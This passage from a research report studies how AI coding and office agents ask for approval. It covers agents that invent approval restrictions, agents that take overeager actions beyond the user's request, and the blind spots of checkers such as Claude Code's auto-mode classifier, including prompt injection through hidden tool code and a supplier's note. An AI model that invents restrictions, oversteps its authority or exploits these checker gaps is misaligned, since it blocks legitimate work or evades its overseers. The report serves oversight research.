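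Chu measured how often summaries contain false restrictions or permissions, using small open models on simulated office and coding tasks. Each task came with a list of the actions that needed approval. On new tasks, 1.2% to 2.4% of summaries contained an invented or exaggerated restriction, such as a claim that publishing to an internal wiki required approval. Fewer summaries, 0.1% to 1.3%, contained a false permission, which could lead the agent to act without authority.

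Most of the restrictions in the development tasks did not begin in the summary. In 46 of 64 cases, the agent had already linked the action to approval in its earlier reasoning, often as a guess. The original instructions said only, "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced this with a sentence saying that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request say so. Two models then completed the same tasks under both versions:

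| | Original sentence | New sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with an unneeded approval request, of 1,920 | 278 | 112 |
| Episodes with a needed approval request, of 1,920 | 1,030 | 1,015 |
| Summaries with an invented restriction | 5.0% | 1.8% |

On another 60 kinds of task, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and the frequency of necessary requests again barely changed. A developer whose agent asks too often should therefore check the agent's instructions before changing its rewards.

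The new sentence worked because every approval the tasks required was written down somewhere. Chu warns that where the rules are unwritten, it could keep an agent from asking for approval it needs. For example, a user may never have written that they want to see emails to their landlord, so an assistant given this sentence might send them without asking.

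## Separate checkers that approve actions in the user's place

An agent trained to finish tasks has a reason to avoid asking for approval, because the user may refuse. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. OpenAI, the researchers' employer, therefore gives the decision to a checker, a separate model that only judges whether a proposed action should run. Anthropic and Microsoft have also built checkers, but the three products respond differently when the checker rejects an action.

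### Which actions auto mode checks

Anthropic's checker is part of auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a research preview, and since August it has been the default on most individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code handles each proposed action in this order:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can block an action, put it to the user or let it run.
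2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder without a check.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that edits inside the project can skip the classifier's check because the user can review them later through version control. Auto mode also suspends broad "allow" rules, such as one that permits any Python command, because they would let some of the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

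### What the classifier receives

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the outputs of its tools. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and instructions hidden in a web page can't reach the classifier directly through tool outputs. A separate probe scans the outputs for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

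When Anthropic added the explanations and outputs, the classifier got worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Given only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier can't tell without the outputs whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of the missing information. It now also receives the project's standing instructions, and before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code checks whether there is any and sends the result to the classifier.

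### How it decides

The built-in rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security and changing shared systems. Anthropic divides them into hard and soft rules. A hard rule blocks an action even if the user asked for it. By default, this applies to sending sensitive data to outsiders. A soft rule blocks an action unless it falls under a listed exception or the user specifically asked for it. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not.

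The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information and can overturn the block. In March, Anthropic published these error rates:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions allowed | Simulated data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
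| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, and the last from 1,000 generated attempts to send data out. The middle column covers only 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The classifier allowed about nine of them, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent, such as "clean up the PR" for a force-push.

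These rates are from before Anthropic replaced the classifier's model, Sonnet 4.6, with Sonnet 5 and lengthened the list of blocked actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Apollo designed those attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

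### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for a safer way to continue. The user sees a notification and can have the agent retry the action with manual approval. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in the prompt. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks.

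In March, a run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, such a run now continues without the blocked action. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, so it reduces these as well as requests for approval.

### Effects hidden from the checker

A command's text may not show what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a "clean" command that removes temporary build files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because each project has a file that defines what "clean" does. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A checker then reads a short report of the effects, such as changed files and attempted connections. If the checker objects, Caper restores the copy to its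 earlier state.

The researchers hid harmful code in tools that users had asked an agent to run. With auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced the built-in classifier. The agent and the classifier ran on models from two other companies, so the test doesn't measure the product as Anthropic ships it. However, a different model would have lacked the same information. Caper's checker blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions of these tasks without the report of effects, and 1.0% with it.

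A trial run works for file changes but not for emails, so Caper cuts off network access during the trial.

### Auto-review and the action guard

Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reviews only the agent's requests to act outside its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review, and Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer route in four cases and asked the user in three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

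In tests, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. But it doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, so an agent allowed to edit a folder could damage the files there unchecked.

According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and the agent's tool outputs. The reviewer can therefore check where a job number came from, but hostile text in a web page can also reach it. After a denial, the agent must find a materially safer approach or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn.

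The action guard in *Magentic-UI*, Microsoft's research prototype, uses a checker to decide when to ask the user. Its fixed labels settle the clear cases, as described earlier, and a language model judges whether the remaining actions need approval because they may be irreversible or harmful. The three systems compare as follows:

| | Actions the checker judges | If the checker objects |
|---|---|---|
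| Auto mode | Those that neither a rule nor a built-in exemption settles | Blocks the action and lets the agent try another way; asks the user after repeated blocks |
| Auto-review | Requests to go beyond the sandbox | Blocks the action; the agent finds a safer way or asks the user |
| Magentic-UI's action guard | Those labeled as possibly irreversible | Asks the user |

### Harm in real sessions

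In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with manual approval in real use. It covered sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Scores of 7 or higher counted as serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

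These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic did not publish how often its system flagged each kind of session. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would appear in about 6.3 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the result.

Users also chose their own mode, and some save manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches from auto mode to manual approval when working on live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions may therefore contain more serious harm partly because more of them involve systems where serious harm is possible. But auto mode sessions may run longer, which gives each one more chances to go wrong. Anthropic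 also ran a controlled experiment with paid testers, which avoids the problem of users choosing their own mode.

The grading could favour auto mode too. If the grading model also tends to treat vague requests as consent, as the classifier does, it will count some of the classifier's mistakes as actions the user asked for. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The comparison suggests that auto mode may do no worse than typical manual approval, but it can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

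### What one standard cannot know

These checkers mostly predict whether an action is harmful or outside the user's request, and by default they apply the same standard to everyone. Research often evaluates them the same way. For example, *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) counts an action as authorised if the task allows changes to everything the action explicitly targets. By that definition, an action can be authorised even if the user would have wanted to review it first.

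Suppose two people use the assistant from the running example. Maya wants supplier emails to go out immediately but likes to approve all spending. Tom doesn't mind small purchases but reads every message before it is sent.

| Proposed action | General checker | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a delivery date with a supplier, as requested | Allow | Send it | Ask first |
| Renew a $30 software subscription, as requested | Allow | Ask first | Pay it |
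| Post the customer list on a public website, without a request | Block | Block | Block |

If both users type "confirm Thursday with the supplier", the checker receives the same request and the same tool call, so its decision will be wrong for one of them. Suppose each user wants to review 12 of the day's 200 actions, and only two of those 12 are harmful or outside the request. A checker that flagged exactly those two would make no mistakes by its own standard, but its recall would be only 17% for each user. If it blocked the two actions instead of asking about them, neither user would get to decide on any of the 12.

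Groschupp and colleagues found similar disagreement over phone permissions. They selected 15 requests that had no clearly right answer, and more than three-quarters of participants agreed on only four of them. Without any personal information, GPT-4o matched the majority's choice on 80% of all the requests in the study. It matched individual participants from 38% to 90% of the time.

Some auto mode users already want to review actions that a general checker could reasonably consider harmless. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, who configured auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, turns auto mode off when the agent reviews a colleague's code, and reads each review before it goes out. Both examples come from Anthropic's own customer stories.

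### Adding personal preferences safely

Users can already express some preferences through Claude Code's "ask" rules, but these match the text of a command. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses the same operation written another way. Users can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier then blocks matching actions. But the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation.

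Learned preferences could cover wishes that the user never wrote down. *Magentic-UI* saves plans for repeated tasks but does not remember preferences. A predictor like the one Wu and colleagues built for data sharing could supply these preferences, but a developer would have to limit what the predictor can change. Many participants in Groschupp and colleagues' study allowed requests that an app had no good reason to make. With personal statements added, the model Mistral Medium 3 allowed 8.8% of such requests against the user's own decision, up from 4.4% without them.

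For the assistant, a developer could combine the different kinds of rule and prediction in this order:

1. Software blocks anything on a list of fixed prohibitions.
2. The user's written rules put certain actions to the user.
3. The general checker blocks actions that are harmful or outside the request.
4. A model of the user's preferences selects actions to escalate from those that remain.
5. The assistant takes the rest without asking.

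With this order, a learned preference can turn an approval into a question but can't approve an action that an earlier step has blocked. Tom's assistant would ask about the supplier email in step 4, or in step 2 if Tom had written a rule, while Maya's would send it. Neither assistant could post the customer list if there were a fixed prohibition on publishing customer data, even if the user had approved many other posts. A developer could also let the preference model turn some of the checker's blocks into questions, so that the user can approve an unusual action that the checker has misjudged.

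Fixed prohibitions need enforcement outside the models. Anthropic notes that Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, so instructions to the model can't change what the rules allow. Preferences written for the classifier are less secure. For example, one developer can override an organisation's soft rule against production deploys by adding an exception, whereas a "deny" rule in the organisation's managed settings blocks the action before it reaches the classifier. In Codex, a user can approve a denied action for one retry, but OpenAI's reviewer judges it again and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

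## How approvals become automatic and what that teaches the system

An "ask" rule or a preference model protects users only if they read the requests it sends them. Many users gradually stop reading and approve whatever appears, a habit called rubber-stamping. They then approve some actions they don't want, and a system that learns from their approvals learns to ask less often.

### How often users say yes

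Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most prompts are for routine commands, and a careful user whose agent proposed something unwanted 3% of the time would also approve 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Part of the gap is probably because a plan contains more to disagree with than a command that runs some tests.

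Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, but it doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

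*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports, 80 of which involved automatic approval. In some of those 80, users knew the risk and accepted it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

### One dangerous command per tester

To measure how carefully people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew that they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. Anthropic then compared the testers with auto mode's classifier on the same commands. These counts follow from its figures:

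| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

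The testers had none of their own files at stake, so they may have read less carefully than they would at work. Each of them saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and doesn't show the same person tiring. The testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, unless the vendor chose at random when the dangerous command appeared. The commands were clearly dangerous, which suits a classifier built to recognise danger. The experiment didn't test generally harmless actions that a particular user would want to stop, such as an email to a supplier.

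Anthropic had the same commercial interest here as in its comparison of real sessions. The next day, the developer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting hidden instructions.

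### An approval game

People are much better at catching threats when they expect them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats, whereas Anthropic's testers missed 86%. But unlike on a normal working day, about 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and the players knew they were being tested.

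People find some harmful commands harder to judge than others. Players approved plainly destructive commands only 11.7% of the time, but approved "npm run analyze" 64.7% of the time. This command runs a script stored in the project, and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed the script's contents. Players missed this and two similar commands 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran hostile code.

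They also refused many safe commands. For example, 45% of the time they refused a command that cleared old build files. Only about one player in five caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players improved over the first few commands but missed more threats towards the end, although Wauters notes that time pressure may explain the later misses.

### Why attention fades

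Hospitals have studied a similar problem for longer. Their record systems warn clinicians about drug interactions and remind them of overdue tests, and clinicians dismiss many of these alerts. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations with the records of 112 clinicians. Clinicians might ignore alerts because they receive too many uninformative ones, or because they respond less to any alert as it is repeated (habituation or desensitisation).

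The results mostly supported the overload explanation. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over time. However, Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so habituation may also occur.

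Research on visual search suggests another reason. People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find them. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues first showed this in 2005, when reducing the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised misses from 7% to 30%. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%.

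Experts have the same difficulty. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than six radiologists who later reviewed all 100 cases in one session.

Unwanted actions are rare, and people searching images are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Approving an email is a different task, but if the same effect occurs there, the user will catch a smaller share of the agent's mistakes as the agent improves. Halving the mistakes would then not halve the number that get past the user.

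Users may also lose the ability to judge the actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long-term use of automated systems weakens the critical thinking that oversight needs, so even a user who reads every prompt might catch fewer problems over time.

### Whether fewer prompts restore attention

If needless prompts cause rubber-stamping, a system that asks only about actions worth reviewing should reduce it. In the opening example, 6% of all actions were worth reviewing, compared with 70% of those the policy selected. Users have more reason to keep reading prompts when most of them are worth reading. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has recommended sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers, and that both Anthropic and Perplexity describe approval fatigue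 as a core vulnerability.

Turan's simulated reviewer starts to tire after 25 requests. When the system asked about every action, 57% of dangerous actions got through. That fell to 42% when it asked about 64% of actions, the best rate in the simulation. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the system asked about 88% of routine actions, and never when it asked about 26%. These results depend on how quickly the reviewer is assumed to tire.

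The evidence from hospitals is mixed. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut alerts by 75% and improved acceptance. But Ancker and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians dismissed.

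The study by Yan includes a direct test with an AI agent. One group of participants approved or denied all 18 actions of the simulated day. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and put the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the user's request:

| | Asked about everything | Asked about selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 18 | 10 |
| Share of prompts that went beyond the request | 39% | 70% |
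| Average time per prompt | 7.9 seconds | 12.0 seconds |
| Approval of actions beyond the request | 40.3% | 46.1% |

Participants who received fewer prompts spent longer on each, perhaps because the remaining actions took more thought, but they didn't stop more of the actions that went beyond the request. The difference in approvals could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that selection did harm. A third group, who wrote their own rules for when to be prompted, approved 66.8% of the actions they saw that went beyond the request, so a user who has chosen "ask" may still approve most of what the agent proposes.

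The test was a weak test of fatigue because participants spent only about two minutes answering prompts. Actions that went beyond the request were also common in both groups. Better selection of which actions to review might help more when a user sees only one unwanted action in 100 prompts, but testing that would require following people for weeks.

### What unread prompts teach the system

Suppose a user would object to 20% of the assistant's emails to suppliers, but reads only half of the approval prompts and approves the rest unread. The recorded objection rate is then 10%. If the assistant asks only when the rate is above 12%, it stops asking. The unwanted emails that the user used to catch, half of the total, now go out with the rest, and the assistant gets no more answers that could correct the 10% estimate.

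The cost rule would support stopping the questions, since an inattentive user prevents little harm, but the emails would still need some other safeguard. The user's attention can also change. If the assistant had dropped some needless questions about file names and the user had then read 80% of the supplier prompts, the record would have shown 16%, and asking would still have been worthwhile.

Exploration doesn't solve this problem, because the random questions go to the same user. If the user reads only half of them, a random sample will also show objections to 10% of the actions. The error can also spread to similar actions. In Ou's model, unread approvals of supplier emails could reduce the number of questions about client emails.

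### Growing trust or growing fatigue

Giving recent answers more weight, as Ou's model does, helps a system keep up with users who change their minds. But a user who reads fewer prompts can leave exactly the same record as one who has fewer objections. Suppose two users each receive prompts about 50 supplier emails a week:

| Week | First user would object to | First user reads | Second user would object to | Second user reads | Objections on both records |
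|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 100% | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 2 | 14% | 100% | 20% | 70% | 14% |
| 3 | 10% | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |

If the assistant uses only the latest week's answers and a threshold of 12%, it stops asking both users after week 3. It then sends five unwanted emails a week for the first user and ten for the second. Averaging all the answers would only delay the mistake. The average after three weeks is 14%, and if the second user kept reading half the prompts, the average would fall below 12% after week 7.

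*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

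Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had only gained trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not measure the code's quality directly. They acknowledge that if the code improved, approving more of it would have been rational.

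*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found both reasons in interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. In the survey, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after many similar requests. Another, trying to finish work on time, often approved requests without much thought. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a system shouldn't treat repeated approvals alone as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future.

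Some users who approve more may have switched to supervising the agent in other ways, like the experienced Claude Code users who interrupt it more often while it works. An approval record might not include those interruptions, so it could make these users look less careful than they are.

### Discounting hurried approvals

Ou's model gives the same weight to an approval after two seconds as to one after two minutes. A developer could give less weight to approvals that came too quickly for the user to have read the request. Suppose the user from the earlier example answers 100 prompts, reading 50 of them. The record contains ten objections, 40 considered approvals and 50 unread ones. The estimated objection rate depends on which approvals the system discards:

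| Approvals discarded | Estimated objection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Half of the unread ones | 13% |
| All of the unread ones | 20% |
| All of the unread ones and half of the considered ones | 33% |

The last row could occur when a user knows the supplier and needs only a second to decide well. The system would then ask too often, which could make the user read even less.

Slow approvals can also be careless. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter and regularly asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, they attributed the added difficulty of finding rare targets mainly to mind wandering. People whose minds wandered also took longer to report that there was no target. The reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues also slowed down, from a median response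 time of 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours in the later half of their reviews, probably because requests waited longer in the queue.

Forcing users to wait before they can approve is unlikely to solve the problem either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists slower responses among several remedies that failed to help people find rare targets. A developer might get better evidence by checking whether the user opened the attachment or scrolled to the end of the message, though neither would prove that the user had read it.

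### Known test items

Airports test baggage screeners by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling the screeners when they have spotted one. An assistant could test its user in a similar way by occasionally showing a request with a known problem, such as an email that quotes the wrong price. Software would have to block the action regardless of the user's answer and keep that answer out of the approval record.

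The assistant could also use test items to correct its estimates. If the user catches five of ten planted problems, they probably notice about half of the real ones, so a recorded objection rate of 10% suggests a true rate of 20%. With only ten tests, however, the user's chance of noticing could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%, which would put the true objection rate between 12% and 53%. Planted problems may also be easier to notice than real ones, in which case the corrected rate would still be too low.

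Tests may make people more attentive as well. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter that appeared in 10% of 250 displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained the letter, with feedback after each, helped students find it more often in the original 250 without many more false alarms. In further experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the added targets resembled the real ones and seemed to come from making targets appear more common. Testing a user with an absurdly high price might therefore train them to notice absurd prices but not one that is slightly out of date.

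This was a high rate, with one added display for every five ordinary ones. At that rate, one or two of the user's ten daily reviews would be tests. Other methods may also work as well as inserted cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. For an assistant, a checker could be the second screener, which wouldn't use any of the user's attention.

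### Permissions that expire

A learned permission could expire, for instance after a month or after 50 emails, much like an approval that lasts only for a session. The assistant would then start asking again, so one careless approval wouldn't stay in effect forever.

Renewal still depends on the user's attention. Suppose that when the permission expires, the assistant asks about the next ten supplier emails and renews the permission if the user approves them all. A user who reads every prompt and would object to 20% of the emails has about an 11% chance of approving all ten. If they read prompts only half the time and approve the rest unread, the chance rises to 35%.

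When permissions expire, the assistant also has to repeat questions, which Ancker and colleagues associated with less attention to all reminders. A developer could reduce this repetition by letting low-risk permissions last longer. The assistant could also ask for renewal at a quiet time and list what it has done under the permission, so the user can judge a month of supplier emails at once instead of answering ten separate prompts.

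### Clearer requests

Users can also approve harmful actions because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that the file contains raw data.

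The researchers tested four versions of the approval prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each person used one version to judge 12 requests, half of which were unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
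| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version quotes the user's restriction and states the combined effect of the earlier steps and the proposed one, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice data. It also links to the steps that support this statement.

Most of the fall in unsafe approvals, from 55.0% to 32.5%, came with the added information. The benefit of the new layout itself is uncertain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range is from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a request's problem depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with both the new layout and the log.

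Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and they warn that habituation may become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare. In the approval game, players could see the contents of the harmful script and still approved it about two-thirds of the time. A clearer prompt also takes longer to read. At 33 seconds each, ten requests a day would take the assistant's user about five and a half minutes, and all 200 would take almost two hours.

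## Auditing whether the right actions reach the user

Clearer requests help users judge the actions they see, but don't help them judge whether the assistant chose the right ones to show. A developer can check this by extending the after-the-fact review of randomly chosen actions, described earlier, into a full audit.

### Why the approval rate is not enough

Suppose a user approved 97 of the assistant's last 100 requests. As with Claude Code's 97%, the rate alone doesn't show whether the user read the requests carefully. It also leaves out every action the assistant took without asking. If it took 10,000 such actions in the same period, the user might have wanted to review none of them or a thousand, and the approval rate would still be 97%.

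*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that no analysis of the items people were shown can fill this gap. The paper studies filters that select documents for people to read, for example in a lawsuit, but the argument also applies to an asking policy. Two users could answer all 100 requests identically, even if the first is content with everything the assistant did alone and the second would have wanted to see all of it. Any method that uses only their approval records gives both users the same estimate. To be right for the second user, the method has to allow for the possibility that the assistant missed all 10,000.

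Lawyers who search large collections of documents face the same problem. They call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion", and *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes early projects that estimated it from a random sample. A developer can do the same with the assistant's actions that the user didn't review.

### The audit step by step

An audit of one user's assistant could work like this:

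1. Software outside the agent logs every action with its context, the policy's score and whether the assistant asked.
2. The developer fixes the asking policy and the size of the sample.
3. Software draws a random sample of the actions that the assistant took without asking, and mixes in the actions it asked about.
4. The user sees each action as it stood just before it ran, with its likely consequences in plain words. The display hides whether the assistant asked and how the action turned out.
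5. The user answers the question "Would you have wanted to see this first?" with yes, no or "can't tell".
6. The developer estimates how many actions the assistant missed, how many questions were needless, and how well the policy ranked the actions.

The log in step 1 needs more than a list of tool names. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records a database call but leaves out the query and the data it returned, so an auditor can't reconstruct what happened. For a consequential action, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends a record that also shows who authorised the action, how long the authorisation lasted, what could have paused the action, who could have stopped it, and what can still be undone.

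The developer freezes the policy in step 2 because an audit can't fairly test a change based on its own results. Suppose the user says they would have wanted to review six actions that the assistant took alone, and the developer lowers the threshold just enough to catch those six. The new policy would look perfect on the same sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore use such answers to design the next policy, which must then be tested on a fresh sample.

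Hiding the assistant's choice in step 4 keeps the user from simply endorsing it. They may still remember some of the prompts, so the audit works better a few days later than on the same evening.

### What a sample without objections can show

Suppose that over 50 working days the assistant takes 10,000 actions without asking and asks the user about another 100. In the audit, the user says they wanted to see 40 of those 100, so the other 60 questions were unnecessary. The user also checks 300 of the 10,000 actions, six per working day, and finds none they would have wanted to see first.

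An audit can find no misses in a random sample of 300 actions even if the assistant missed many that the user would have wanted to see. If the assistant left 10,000 actions unshown and the user would have wanted to see 1% of them, the sample would contain none of those with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A developer who finds none can therefore be 95% confident only that the share is below about 1%, or 100 actions. If the assistant missed 100 and caught 40, it caught 29% of the actions the user would have wanted to see.

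In general, after n answers without a yes, the true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Larger samples would give these limits:

| Actions checked, with no yes | Most the assistant could have missed | Lowest share caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 290 | 12% |
| 300 | about 100 | 29% |
| 1,000 | about 30 | 57% |
| 2,600 | about 10 | 80% |

At six a day, checking 2,600 actions would take more than 430 working days. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that, in general, choosing the actions more cleverly can't avoid this much checking. To rule out m or more misses among N actions, an audit has to check on the order of N/m of them, even if it picks each one based on earlier answers.

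The simple estimate from the same sample would be that the assistant missed nothing, a recall of 100%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that small samples often give this false impression. In one example, a search finds 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among 100,000 others, so its recall is 25%. An evaluator who samples 100 of the found documents and 100 of the others would estimate 31% on average. About one time in 20, none of the 100 documents sampled from the others would be relevant, and the estimate would be 100%. Webber adds that people who evaluate their own systems have a reason to keep samples small, because a small sample is less likely to turn up a miss.

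A margin of error can mislead in the same way. Samples of 2,399 documents became common in legal review because they estimate elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, to within two percentage points. But two percent of 10,000 actions is 200 actions. An audit that guaranteed only that margin couldn't rule out an assistant that caught 40 of the actions it should have and missed 200, which is a recall of 17%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately samples can measure recall.

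### Checking high-stakes actions more often

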